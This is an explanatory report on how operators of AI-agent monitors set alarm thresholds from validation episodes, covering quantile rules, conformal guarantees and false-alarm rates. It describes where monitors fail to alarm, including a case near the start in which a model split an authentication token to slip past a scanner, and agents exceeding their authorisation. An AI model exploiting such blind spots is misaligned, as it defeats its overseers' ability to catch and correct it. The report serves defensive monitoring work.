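# How many validation episodes an AI monitor needs to set its alarm threshold

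## How a monitor turns scores of normal episodes into an alarm threshold

A behavioural monitor is a program that watches an AI agent and raises an alarm when the agent's behaviour looks wrong. The agent is a language model that runs in a loop. At each step it reads the history so far and either writes text or calls a tool, such as a web search or a shell command, whose output is added to the history. One complete run on a task is an *episode*. The monitor gives each episode a number, the *score*, and raises an alarm if the score is above a fixed *threshold*. Operators commonly derive the threshold from the scores of episodes they believe to be normal, and how far anyone can trust the resulting alarm rate depends largely on the number of those episodes.

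### From a recorded run to an alarm

agentnorm, a small open-source Python library, shows the steps in their plainest form. It records every tool call in a run: the tool, the arguments, the size of the result and whose data the call touched. Five detectors then compute a score each, for the volume of data returned, the order of the calls, access to another customer's resources, the use of unfamiliar tools and the number of calls. In the example in its documentation, which uses 300 normal runs as history, an attempt to copy data out of the system scores 7.98 on volume against a threshold of 2.17.

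Other monitors compute their scores differently. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) uses a second language model to rate how suspicious the agent's behaviour is in each message, from 1 to 10, and flags the first message whose rating reaches the threshold, so an episode's score is in effect its highest rating. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) studies probes, which are small classifiers that read the agent's internal activations. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) adds up signs of trouble in an agent that operates a desktop computer, such as unusual screen changes and phrases like "going in circles", and raises an alarm when the running total gets too high.

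How many false alarms an operator can tolerate also depends on what happens after an alarm, which varies between systems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a long-running model that split an authentication token into fragments to get it past a scanner. Each step could look acceptable even when the sequence was not, so OpenAI built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. The classifier in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* judges a coding agent's actions one at a time. A blocked agent tries another approach, and a human takes over only after three denials in a row or twenty in total. Anthropic extended this arrangement to most individual and team subscribers in August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). A false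 alarm there usually leads to one retry, which is far less disruptive than ending the run. The classifier's false-alarm rate is also measured per action, so it can't be read as a rate per episode.

### Why normal episodes alone

A monitor's *false-alarm rate* is the share of normal episodes that raise an alarm. Its *false-negative rate* is the share of misbehaving episodes that raise none, and its detection rate is one minus the false-negative rate. Raising the alarm threshold lowers the false-alarm rate but increases the false-negative rate. Adding a second stage to Anthropic's classifier had the same effect. The first stage, a fast filter, blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of "overeager" ones, in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised. The second stage, which reasons about whatever the filter flagged, cut false alarms to 0.4% but increased misses to 17%.

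An operator with plenty of both normal and anomalous episodes could set the threshold using both, but few operators have that many. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' real work, but it measured misses on only 52 real overeager actions. These examples are scarce because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone has to capture and label it. *TrajAD* (2026) describes the lack of datasets that contrast normal with anomalous agent runs as an obstacle to the whole field, and builds one by perturbing good runs.

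Manufactured misbehaviour is a poor guide for setting the threshold. The developer of agentnorm tested it on 4,000 benign runs and 200 runs containing generated attacks, and it caught every attack at every setting across a tenfold range of false-alarm budgets. The developer rightly concludes in the documentation that the attacks are far from the decision boundary and that the test is easy. If every threshold in a wide range catches every attack, the attacks give no reason to prefer one threshold to another.

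A monitor may also encounter misbehaviour that nobody has thought of. OpenAI paused its long-running model because of failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. Control engineers faced the same problem earlier. In *Finite sample guarantees for quantile estimation*, Umsonst, Ruths and Sandberg (2021) tune the detector only on normal behaviour because the nature of the anomalies in a system like a power grid is mostly unknown. Kumar and colleagues likewise calibrate on successful runs of computer-use agents and need no labelled failures. As a result, their guarantee covers false alarms but not detection.

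The normal episodes must also be new to the monitor. According to *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a per-episode threshold set on the episodes that trained the probe does not transfer to other episodes. Kumar and colleagues therefore split their successful runs, fit the monitor on one part and choose the threshold on the other. A *validation episode* is one that is believed to be normal, kept out of the monitor's training and used only to set the threshold.

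### Why a budget and not F1

Machine-learning papers often summarise a detector by its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the detection rate). *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026), for example, reports F1 of 0.88 to 0.94 for an agent anomaly detector on balanced sets. But precision depends on how common misbehaviour is, and whoever builds a benchmark chooses that rate.

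Suppose a monitor catches 80% of misbehaving episodes and alarms on 1% of normal ones. On a benchmark with 1,000 episodes of each kind, it raises 800 true alarms and 10 false ones, for an F1 of 0.88. If only one episode in a thousand misbehaves, the same monitor at the same threshold raises 80 true alarms and 999 false ones among 100,000 episodes. Precision drops to 7% and F1 to 0.14. Security analysts know this as the base-rate fallacy, which Axelsson formalised for intrusion detection. Two decades later, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) lists it among the main causes of alert fatigue. A threshold that maximises F1 on a balanced benchmark is tuned to a proportion of misbehaving episodes that no deployment will see.

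The false-alarm rate is the share of normal episodes that raise an alarm, so it doesn't depend on how rare misbehaviour is. Operators can therefore cap it at a fixed *false-alarm budget*, α. Pramod and colleagues state the task as maximising detection within this budget. Lowering a threshold can only add alarms, both true and false, so the best threshold for a given monitor is the lowest one that stays within the budget. Gao also describes an alternative, in which the operator assigns a value to each detection and a penalty to each false alarm and maximises the difference, but few operators have the figures this requires.

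Practical limits, rather than statistics, determine the size of the false-alarm budget. Pramod and colleagues base theirs on how much humans can review, and use 10%. They cite earlier work on AI control by Greenblatt and colleagues, in which reviewers could examine only 2% of trajectories. The disruption caused by each intervention can also limit the budget. For robots that stop and reset at every alarm, *RESCUE* (2026) calculates a tolerable false-alarm rate of roughly 2 to 3%, before allowing for the detector's imperfections. The monitors it examined were tuned for a nominal 5% but reached about 7%. People may also turn off a device that raises too many false alarms. Umsonst and colleagues cite a survey of 460 anaesthetists who had deliberately turned off an alarm device, of whom 68.2% gave too many false alarms as a reason.

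A false-alarm budget limits the rate of false alarms, not their number, as *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) points out for industrial plants. With a 1% budget, an agent that completes 200 normal episodes a day may trigger two false alarms daily, and one that completes 20,000 may trigger 200.

### Ten scores

Suppose that ten validation episodes received these scores, sorted from the most to the least suspicious:

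4.3, 2.6, 2.1, 1.8, 1.5, 1.2, 1.1, 0.9, 0.7, 0.4

The score at a given rank in such a list is an *order statistic*. Rank 1 here is the highest score, 4.3. (Umsonst and colleagues count up from the smallest, so their rank 10 would be rank 1 here.) An episode raises an alarm only if its score is strictly above the threshold, so a score equal to the threshold does not. In *PrefixGuard* (2026), comparing scores at too low a numerical precision caused tied scores to raise alarms, which inflated both the false alarms and the detections of several monitors.

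The *quantile* for a budget α is the smallest threshold t for which

P(score of a normal episode > t) ≤ α.

With only ten scores, we estimate the probability as the fraction of them above the threshold. A budget of 20% allows two of the ten to lie above it, so the quantile is the third-highest score, 2.1. To see which misbehaving episodes a threshold would miss, suppose we also have scores from five of them, which an operator would not normally have: 7.5, 3.8, 3.0, 2.4 and 1.6.

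| Threshold | Normal episodes above it | Misbehaving episodes missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 5 |
| 2.6 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 5 |
| 4.3 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 5 |

The share of normal episodes above the threshold jumps each time the threshold crosses a score. With ten scores, the share can be 10% or 20% but nothing in between, so an operator with a budget of 15% must use the threshold 2.6, which gives 10%. Plotting software will draw a sloping line between these two points, but no threshold produces the values between them. If the budget is 5%, the only score in the list that can serve as the threshold is the highest.

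These shares describe the ten observed episodes. The *true false-alarm rate* of the threshold 2.1 is the probability that a new normal episode scores above 2.1, which may not be 20%. Ten other normal episodes would have given a different threshold with a different true rate.

To apply the old scores to a new normal episode, we assume that the episodes are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. The new episode is then equally likely to take any rank among the old ones. An eleventh episode could score above all ten, below all of them, or in one of the nine gaps between them. Leaving ties aside, each of these eleven places has probability 1/11, including the place above the highest score, 4.3. Independent draws from one unchanging distribution are exchangeable, but episodes generally aren't if the operator replaced the underlying model halfway through the series, because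 the later ones may score systematically higher.

From here on, high scores are suspicious, and "the 1% quantile" means the cut-off for the most suspicious 1% of normal scores, which a statistics textbook would call the 99th percentile. Some monitors give suspicious outputs low scores instead. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) scores the probability that an output is safe and raises an alarm when the score falls below the threshold. In that case, the minimum normal score takes the place of the maximum. Reversing the sign of every score converts one convention to the other.

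### Forty episodes and a 1% budget

In the running example, an operator has one agent, one monitor that gives each episode a single score, and 40 validation episodes. Every alarm stops the run and calls a person, so the operator sets a false-alarm budget of 1%, meaning at most one false alarm per hundred normal episodes in the long run.

The numbers are realistic. The documentation of agentnorm describes a case with 40 runs and a quantile of 0.2%. The quantile is this small because the library divides a 1% budget among five detectors, which could together fire on about 5% of normal runs if each fired on 1%. The library still sets a threshold, but warns that 0.2% needs at least 500 runs, that the threshold has fallen back to the highest score observed, and that the true false-alarm rate "will exceed the budget". The last claim is too strong, since the highest of 40 scores may be high enough,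 but the operator cannot tell from those scores whether it is. The running example uses only one kind of score, so it doesn't divide its 1% budget, but 1% of 40 episodes is still only 0.4 of an episode.

The first of the operator's three questions is whether 40 episodes are enough to set a threshold at all. Software will nearly always return a number, but a stricter procedure may set no finite threshold, in which case the monitor never alarms. Gao's procedure did this on a benchmark of web agents, where 23 independent normal cases were too few for even a 10% false-alarm budget. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) had five calibration runs on real robots, too few for a 10% threshold, so it aimed for 50% instead and reported no false-alarm rate for the real-robot runs.

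Even if a monitor has a threshold, its true false-alarm rate may exceed the budget. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which hostile instructions reach an agent through its tools, two of Gao's monitors had thresholds intended for 10% false alarms but produced 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases. Too few validation episodes can cause such a gap, and so can a difference between those episodes and later ones. More episodes of the same kind would not correct for that difference.

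A threshold can meet its false-alarm budget without detecting anything, since an infinite threshold satisfies every budget. Even a monitor that ranks episodes well overall may fail at the threshold in use. Another of Gao's monitors on AgentDojo would rank a random unsafe attempt above a random safe one about 92% of the time, yet at its threshold for a 5% budget it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. In PrefixGuard's experiments, at a nominal budget of 10%, 25 of 48 runs raised no alert on any test episode, because successful episodes had reached the highest risk level so often that only a threshold above that level could meet the budget.

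## What a quantile returns when there are few episodes

The operator in the running example has 40 scores. The five highest are

5.2, 4.1, 3.6, 3.3, 3.1

and the other 35 are lower. A budget α allows at most αn of the n scores to lie above the threshold. For a budget of 10%, αn is 4, so the threshold is the fifth-highest score, 3.1. For 5% it is the third-highest, 3.6. For 1%, αn is only 0.4. Rounding down leaves no episodes above the threshold, and the lowest threshold with that property is the maximum, 5.2.

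The same thing happens for every budget below 1/n, which is 2.5% here. Budgets of 2%, 1% and 0.1% all give a threshold of 5.2, so tightening the budget from 2% to 0.1% doesn't change the monitor.

### Three rules on the same forty scores

The calculation above is the *nearest-rank* rule. It takes the score at rank ⌊αn⌋ + 1, counted from the top, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down.

Most software does something else unless the user asks for nearest rank. The quantile function in NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python, interpolates linearly by default. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest, numbers them from 0 to n − 1, and goes to position (1 − α)(n − 1). For 40 scores and a 1% budget the position is 0.99 × 39 = 38.61, which is 61% of the way from the second-highest score to the highest. The threshold is therefore

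4.1 + 0.61 × (5.2 − 4.1) = 4.77.

The highest validation score is above the 4.77 threshold, so 1 of the 40 validation episodes would raise an alarm, which is 2.5% against a budget of 1%. Interpolation can therefore exceed the budget even on the scores used to set the threshold. *quantile.numeric*, a help page from a US Geological Survey statistics package, gives a smaller example, in which four of the numbers 1 to 14 are above their default 75th percentile, which is more than 25%. With a 1% budget and no ties, linear interpolation leaves exactly one score above the threshold for any sample of 2 to 101 scores.

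An interpolated threshold also changes with the budget in a way the data can't justify. Lowering the budget to 0.1% raises the threshold from 4.77 to 5.16, an apparently stricter setting, but both values are linear interpolations between the same two scores. Interpolation doesn't show how many normal episodes would score between 4.77 and 5.16.

The third rule comes from conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods whose guarantees need only exchangeable data. It counts the new episode along with the old ones, so it works with n + 1 in place of n. *PrefixGuard* sets its alarm thresholds this way. From the lowest score upwards, the rule takes the score at rank

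k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where ⌈x⌉ means x rounded up. If k is greater than n, the threshold is infinite. For 40 scores and a 1% budget, 41 × 0.99 = 40.59, so k is 41. There is no 41st score, and the monitor never alarms.

Counted from the top, the conformal rank is ⌊α(n + 1)⌋. The threshold is finite only if this is at least 1, which requires

n ≥ 1/α − 1.

To return a number, the rule needs at least 9 episodes for a 10% budget, 19 for a 5% budget, 99 for a 1% budget and 499 for a 0.2% budget.

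The next table gives the rank from the top that each rule uses for a 1% budget. A rank of 1.39 means a point 39% of the way from the highest score down to the second-highest.

| Episodes | Nearest rank | Linear interpolation | Conformal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 1.39 | none (infinite threshold) |
| 99 | 1 | 1.98 | 1 |
| 100 | 2 | 1.99 | 1 |
| 199 | 2 | 2.98 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 10.99 | 10 |

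With 40 validation episodes, the choice of quantile rule determines whether the monitor can raise an alarm, whereas with 1,000 it only moves the threshold by about one rank in ten.

### Why software rarely reports the problem

*Sample Quantiles*, the help page for the quantile function in the statistics language R, lists nine definitions of a sample quantile. For the 40 scores and a 1% budget, seven return the maximum, 5.2. The other two are linear interpolation and a close variant, which returns 4.76. R and SciPy, a scientific library built on NumPy, have the same default as NumPy. SAS, Minitab and SPSS use other definitions, and Stata has a quantile function that defaults to yet another, named "tukey".

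Minitab and SPSS use a definition that is also based on n + 1. It puts the quantile at position 41 × 0.99 = 40.59 in the sorted list, which the conformal rule rounds up to 41, but the list has only 40 scores. SciPy offers this definition as an option and uses the last score for any position beyond the end of the list. It therefore returns 5.2, and nothing in the result shows that the position was out of range.

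An operator who implements the conformal rule with NumPy can get a finite threshold instead of an infinite one in a similar way. If the rule calls for the 41st smallest of 40 scores, the quantile level is 41/40, but NumPy accepts only levels from 0 to 1. Capping the level at 1 avoids the error, but the program then returns the largest score. The code needs a separate check that k is at most n.

### The grid of attainable rates

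Exchangeability explains the n + 1. Ties aside, a new normal episode has 41 equally likely places among 40 old scores. If the threshold is the score at rank r from the top, r of those places lie above it, so the new episode raises an alarm with probability r/41. The possible rates form a grid:

0, 1/41, 2/41, 3/41, … or 0%, 2.4%, 4.9%, 7.3%, …

A budget of 1% falls between the first two values on the grid. The conformal rule takes the highest grid value within the budget, ⌊(n + 1)α⌋/(n + 1). Araz and Spannowsky (2026) prove this in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* for particle physics, where ordinary collisions take the place of normal episodes. Their proof assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution. With 40 episodes and a 10% budget, the attained rate is 4/41, or 9.8%, which uses nearly all of the budget, but with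 a 1% budget the attained rate is zero.

| Rule, 1% budget | Threshold | Validation episodes above it | Average true false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest rank | 5.2 | 0 of 40 | 2.4% |
| Linear interpolation | 4.77 | 1 of 40 | between 2.4% and 4.9% |
| Conformal | infinite | 0 of 40 | 0% |

The rates in the last column are averages over all the sets of 40 episodes that the operator might have collected. The rate for any one set can be higher or lower, and a threshold set at the maximum of the 40 scores exceeds a 1% budget in about two sets out of three. For linear interpolation, the average depends on the unknown shape of the score distribution between the top two ranks.

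Some software applies the conformal rule by computing a p-value for each new episode instead of a threshold:

p = (1 + number of validation scores ≥ new score) / (n + 1).

The monitor raises an alarm if p is at most α. Suppose a new episode scores 50, almost ten times the highest validation score. No validation score is as high, so p = 1/41 = 2.4%. This is above α = 1%, so the monitor raises no alarm. A score of 5,000 would give the same p. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) point out in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* that a small calibration set limits how small a p-value can be. Dropping the two 1s from the formula would give p = 0 and an alarm, but would turn the conformal rule back into the nearest-rank rule, whose average rate is 2.4%.

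A score of 50 raises no alarm, even though no normal episode has exceeded 5.2, because calling it abnormal requires assuming that normal scores quickly become rare above 5.2. That assumption may well be correct, but the conformal guarantee has to hold even if it is false. For instance, one normal episode in 50 might score above 40, and a sample of 40 episodes could easily include none of those. An operator can still reasonably use the highest observed score as the threshold, as long as nobody calls it a 1% threshold.

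### The agentnorm warning

One practical way to handle the collapse is to warn the user, as agentnorm does. Each of its five detectors gets a 0.2% share of the budget. The developer's documentation shows the warning for 75 runs as well as for the 40 mentioned earlier. In both cases the threshold is the observed maximum, and the stated minimum is 500 runs.

The figure of 500 is 1/0.002, the sample size at which αn reaches 1. The conformal rule would require 499. Most of the requirement comes from splitting the 1% budget across detectors, because a single detector with the whole budget would need 100 runs.

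A detector that falls back to the maximum score from 40 runs as its threshold has an average false-alarm rate of 1/41, or 2.4%, about twelve times its 0.2% budget. With 75 runs the rate is 1.3%, more than six times the budget. If all five detectors fall back after 40 runs, together they could alarm on as many as 12% of normal runs on average, against a budget of 1%. The combined rate would be lower if the detectors often fired on the same runs or their scores had many ties.

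Small samples are likely to recur because the library starts a new baseline whenever the agent's version changes. The project is at an early stage, and its developer reports validating it on real traffic from one deployment with tens of runs, few enough to trigger the warning. The warning is still better than a bare number from a quantile function, because with it the operator knows that the threshold delivered is not the 1% threshold requested.

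### Ties and coarse scores

So far every score has been different, but many monitors produce only a few distinct values. The language-model monitor of Pramod and colleagues, for example, rates messages from 1 to 10. Suppose that six of 40 normal episodes receive the top rating of 10 and that the budget is 10%. The conformal rule sets the threshold at the fourth-highest score, which is 10. If the monitor alarms on scores equal to the threshold, it flags all six episodes, or 15%. If it alarms only on scores above the threshold, it never flags any episode, because the scale ends at 10.

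Strict comparison is the safe choice because ties can't push the average false-alarm rate over the budget, though it can leave part of the budget unused. In agentnorm's quick-start example, the detectors for unfamiliar tools and for other customers' data both have a threshold of exactly 0, so only strict comparison keeps a normal run that scores 0 from raising an alarm. The code in *PrefixGuard* alarms at or above the threshold, but it first raises the threshold to the next number the computer can represent, which has the same effect. In some runs, rounding to 32 bits removed this tiny increment, so the tied scores mentioned earlier raised alarms.

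The silent monitors in that work show how coarse scores can keep a monitor from raising alarms. They are finite automata. Each step moves the agent's run into one of a limited number of states, each state has a fixed risk, and the run's score is the highest risk it reaches. The researchers trained 48 automata as a comparison for their main method, one for each combination of four benchmarks, four limits on the number of states and three random seeds. The 25 that stayed silent at a 10% budget included all twelve on WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, and none of the twelve on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations.

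The counts are clearest for a second group of automata, which the researchers built by merging similar states. On WebArena there were 136 successful runs for setting the threshold. The conformal rule gives k = ⌈137 × 0.9⌉ = 124, so at most 12 of the 136 may lie above the threshold. But between 15 and 62 of them, depending on the automaton, reached the state with the highest risk. Alarming on that state would flag too many successful runs, and a threshold low enough to alarm on a less risky state would still include it, so none of these automata raised any alarms. A neural network that scored the same runs produced 135 or 136 distinct values, so its threshold fell between individual runs, and it detected 51% to 66% of the failed runs.

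The size of the calibration pool can't be the main cause of the silence, which the researchers attribute to applying a single cut-off to a small pool. On TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, they had 1,111 successful runs for calibration, and six of the twelve comparison automata were still silent. If 23% of normal runs reach the top state, which was the average on WebArena, a larger sample will only measure that 23% more accurately. Finer scores did help on SkillsBench, another agent benchmark. Allowing the merged automata to keep roughly 80 to 170 states instead of 9 to 14 reduced the silent runs from 13 of 24 to one, with little change in how well the automata ranked episodes.

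Random tie-breaking is another remedy, and Araz and Spannowsky note that it restores the exact rates of the grid. In the example with six top ratings, a new episode rated 10 brings the total to seven, and the budget allows alarms on four of them, so the monitor would raise an alarm with probability 4/7. The average rate is then 4/41, as it would be without ties. However, two identical episodes can be treated differently, which is hard to explain to the person whose run was stopped.

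### One odd episode

A threshold equal to the maximum depends on a single episode. Suppose a website was down during the operator's highest-scoring episode, and the agent repeated the same request for an hour before giving up. The episode is harmless, but the monitor scores it 11.8 instead of 5.2. The threshold therefore rises from 5.2 to 11.8, even though the other 39 scores are unchanged.

| Rule and budget | Threshold before | Threshold after |
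|---|---|---|
| Nearest rank, 1% | 5.2 | 11.8 |
| Linear interpolation, 1% | 4.77 | 8.80 |
| Nearest rank, 10% | 3.1 | 3.1 |

An agent that copies out customer data and scores 7.5 would have raised an alarm at either of the original 1% thresholds, but not at the new ones. The 1% thresholds rise with the odd score without limit, by the same amount under nearest rank and by 61% of that amount under linear interpolation. The 10% threshold doesn't move, because it depends on the fifth-highest score.

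Collecting a few more episodes doesn't lower the threshold, because the threshold is the highest score and adding episodes never lowers a maximum. Under the nearest-rank rule, the 1% threshold stays at 11.8 or rises until the operator has 100 episodes, when it becomes the second-highest score. From then on, a single odd episode can't push the threshold above the highest score among the other episodes. The conformal rule starts using the second-highest score at 199 episodes.

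Deleting the odd episode is correct if a review finds that the agent was misbehaving. But if the episode was normal, it should stay in the data, because websites will go down again after deployment. Without the episode, the nearest-rank threshold is 4.1, the highest of the remaining 39 scores. If one normal episode in 40 runs into such an outage and scores around 11.8, those episodes alone produce a false-alarm rate of 2.5%.

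## The true false-alarm rate of a threshold set from n episodes

A threshold set at the highest of 40 scores has a false-alarm rate of 2.4% on average over all the sets of episodes the operator might have collected, but the operator has only one set. In some sets the highest score happens to be extreme, and almost no new normal episode will exceed it. In others none of the 40 scores is unusually high, and the true rate is 7% or more. An exact formula describes how the true rate varies from set to set, and it is the same for every monitor whose scores have no ties.

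### The Beta law

A normal episode's *tail share* is the share of all normal episodes that score higher than it does. A threshold set at an episode's score has a true false-alarm rate equal to the episode's tail share. For example, if 3% of normal episodes score above 4.1, an episode that scores 4.1 has a tail share of 0.03, and a threshold of 4.1 has a true false-alarm rate of 3%.

The operator doesn't know the tail shares of the 40 episodes but does know their distribution. A randomly chosen normal episode has a 3% chance of being among the most suspicious 3%, a 20% chance of being among the most suspicious 20%, and so on, so its tail share is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. This holds for any continuous score distribution. Doubling every score, or taking its logarithm, doesn't change the tail shares.

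The higher a score, the smaller its tail share, so the r-th highest of n scores has the r-th smallest tail share. If the episodes are independent, the true false-alarm rate of a threshold set at that score is therefore the r-th smallest of n independent random numbers between 0 and 1.

The r-th smallest number is above x exactly when at most r − 1 of the n numbers are below x. Each of them is below x with probability x, so

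P(true rate > x) = Σ C(n, j) xʲ (1 − x)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, …, r − 1,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j episodes out of n. Statisticians call this the Beta distribution with parameters r and n − r + 1, or Beta(r, n − r + 1). Gao uses it to set thresholds for agent monitors.

The mean follows from a symmetry. The n random numbers cut the interval from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps. Bending the interval into a circle turns its two ends into one more point, and no gap on the circle differs from any other, so each has an expected length of 1/(n + 1). The r-th smallest number lies at the end of r gaps. Its mean is

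r/(n + 1),

which is the grid of attainable rates from the previous section. Umsonst and colleagues also give the variance. With ranks counted from the top, it is

r(n + 1 − r) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2)).

The standard deviation divided by the mean is approximately 1/√r when r is small compared with n, so the relative uncertainty of the false-alarm rate depends mainly on the rank of the threshold. The standard deviation is about as large as the mean when the threshold is set at the highest score, about a third of the mean at the 10th-highest, and about a tenth at the 100th-highest.

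A simulation by Umsonst and colleagues supports the claim that the shape of the score distribution doesn't matter. They set 1,000 thresholds for a 5% budget, each from a fresh sample of 2,180 scores, the size given by their formula, and measured each threshold's false-alarm rate on a million new scores. Under the Beta law, about 3% of these thresholds should have a true rate outside 4% to 6%. The simulated share was 3.1% for a chi-squared distribution, where extreme values are rare, and 2.7% for a Lévy distribution, where they are so common that the mean is infinite.

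Gao points out that when scores can tie and the comparison with the threshold is strict, the Beta law gives an upper bound on the true false-alarm rate. Dependence between episodes is a more serious problem. Exchangeability is enough for the true rate to average r/(n + 1), but the spread that the Beta law gives around that average also requires independence.

### When the threshold is the highest score

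With r = 1 the sum has a single term, and the chance that the true rate exceeds the budget is

(1 − α)ⁿ.

A threshold set at the highest score is too low only if none of the n episodes came from the most suspicious fraction α of normal behaviour. Each episode has probability 1 − α of falling outside that fraction.

With 20 episodes, the true false-alarm rate averages 4.8%, but the central 90% of rates run from about 0.3% to 13.9%, and the 20 scores can't show where in this range a particular threshold falls. With 40 episodes, the range is 0.1% to 7.2%. Half of all thresholds set from 40 episodes have a true rate below 1.7%, but a minority with much higher rates pull the average up to 2.4%. The chance that the true rate exceeds the operator's 1% budget is 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%.

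The formula also shows how often agentnorm is right to warn that a threshold at the observed maximum "will exceed" a detector's 0.2% budget:

| Runs | Average true rate | Chance that it exceeds 0.2% | Rate exceeded in one set out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.4% | 92% | 7.2% |
| 75 | 1.3% | 86% | 3.9% |
| 500 | 0.2% | 37% | 0.6% |

At 40 and 75 episodes, the warning is nearly always correct. At 500 episodes, the library's minimum, the average false-alarm rate matches the 0.2% budget, but more than a third of validation sets still give a threshold that is too low. For any small budget α, a threshold set at the maximum of 1/α episodes has about a 37% chance of producing a false-alarm rate above α. Using 1/α episodes therefore fixes the collapsed quantile but doesn't ensure that the threshold meets the budget.

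Under the nearest-rank rule, adding the 500th run moves the threshold from the highest score to the second-highest, which raises the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 0.2% from 37% to 74%. The conformal rule keeps the threshold at the highest score until there are 999 runs.

### On average, or for the set in hand

A rule for choosing a threshold can have either of two guarantees about false alarms. An average guarantee keeps the mean true false-alarm rate, taken over all possible validation sets, within the budget. A confidence guarantee keeps the true rate within the budget for at least a share 1 − δ of those sets. With δ = 5%, at most one set in twenty leads to a threshold whose true rate exceeds the budget. In this report, a *certified* threshold is one with a confidence guarantee.

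Schirmer and colleagues state a selection rule for each. Turned round so that high scores are suspicious, and with k for the number of validation scores above a candidate threshold, their rule for the average guarantee takes the lowest threshold with

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

Adding 1 amounts to assuming that the next episode will raise an alarm. This method is called conformal risk control. For a yes-or-no outcome such as an alarm, it gives the same threshold as the conformal rule in the previous section.

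For the confidence guarantee, the rule first computes an upper confidence bound U on the true false-alarm rate, which depends on k, n and δ. It then takes the lowest threshold with

U(k, n, δ) ≤ α.

Schirmer and colleagues compute U from the Hoeffding–Bentkus inequality, which also covers losses anywhere between 0 and 1. The Beta law gives an exact answer for alarms. Gao sets the threshold at the lowest score for which the chance of exceeding the budget is at most δ. If the highest score fails this test, the monitor abstains.

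At a budget of 1%, neither rule returns a threshold for the running example. At 10%, the two rules return different thresholds. The nearest-rank rule is included for comparison, and δ is 5%.

| Rule, 40 episodes, 10% budget | Rank from the top | Threshold | Average true rate | Chance that it exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest rank | 5 | 3.1 | 12.2% | 63% |
| Average guarantee | 4 | 3.3 | 9.8% | 42% |
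| Confidence guarantee | 1 | 5.2 | 2.4% | 1.5% |

Here the confidence guarantee raises the threshold from 3.3 to 5.2, which brings the average false-alarm rate down to only a quarter of the 10% allowed. The next lower score, 4.1, can't be used as the threshold because the false-alarm rate would have an 8% chance of exceeding 10%, which is more than δ allows.

More episodes don't make the average guarantee turn into a confidence guarantee. At a 5% budget, the average rule first returns a finite threshold at 19 episodes. In each row below the average true rate is exactly 5%:

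| Episodes | Rank from the top | Central 90% range of the true rate | Chance that it exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | 0.3% to 14.6% | 38% |
| 99 | 5 | 2.0% to 9.0% | 44% |
| 999 | 50 | 3.9% to 6.2% | 48% |

As the number of episodes grows, the chance of exceeding the budget rises towards one half, because the rule targets a mean rate of 5% and the distribution becomes more symmetric around that mean. But the excess tends to be smaller. With 19 episodes, an unlucky operator might have a rate of 14%, while with 999 it might be 6%, which few people would notice.

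The appropriate guarantee depends on how many thresholds an operator sets. If a company calibrates hundreds of monitors, each on its own validation episodes, and the monitors handle similar numbers of episodes, its total number of false alarms will be close to the average, so the average guarantee describes its workload well. An operator with one agent draws only one validation set, and its false-alarm rate depends on that set. Schirmer and colleagues recommend the confidence rule when a single violation has serious consequences and there are enough calibration samples.

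Even the confidence guarantee applies to only one threshold at a time, and Gao warns against extending it to a series of redeployments. Suppose an operator recalibrates every month on new, independent episodes, and each threshold has a 5% chance of exceeding the false-alarm budget. The chance that at least one of the year's twelve thresholds exceeds it is 46%.

### What certification costs on real monitors

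Gao set certified thresholds from four data sets with δ = 5%. The normal cases were inputs without high stakes, requests that a model went on to answer, AgentDojo cases and web-agent tasks. The table compares the certified rank for a 10% budget with the rank the average rule would have used on the same number of cases.

| Data set | Normal cases | Rank, average guarantee | Rank, confidence guarantee |
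|---|---|---|---|
| Web agents | 23 | 2 | none |
| High-stakes inputs | 69 | 7 | 3 |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| Refusals | 372 | 37 | 28 |

With 69 cases, certification leaves less than half as many normal scores at or above the threshold as there would be without it. With 372 cases, it leaves about three quarters as many, so the proportional reduction shrinks as the sample grows.

Certification also lowered detection in the refusal data, where the monitor predicts from a model's activations whether the model will refuse a request. Without certification, a threshold set for a nominal 10% false-alarm rate caught 81.3% of the refusals, but its false-alarm rate on the test cases was 11.4%. The certified threshold caught 77.8%, which is 3.5 percentage points less, and its false-alarm rate was 8.7%, within the 10% budget. Test rates are estimates, so this one comparison can't confirm the guarantee.

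The Beta law can also help distinguish bad luck from other causes of a high false-alarm rate. Gao's AgentDojo monitor had 18.7% false alarms at a 10% budget. Its certified threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 scores, so on average only about 3.7 of the 75 test cases should have exceeded it, but 14 did. Gao calculated a 0.17% chance of 14 or more, allowing for both the random position of the threshold and the limited number of test cases. A small validation set is therefore a poor explanation, and Gao concludes that the test cases differed from the validation cases.

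### The two rules on mathematical reasoning and red teaming

Schirmer and colleagues compared the average rule and the confidence rule on language model outputs. Each output was a sequence of steps, and a verifier scored it as it grew. The monitor flagged the whole sequence at the first step whose score crossed the threshold.

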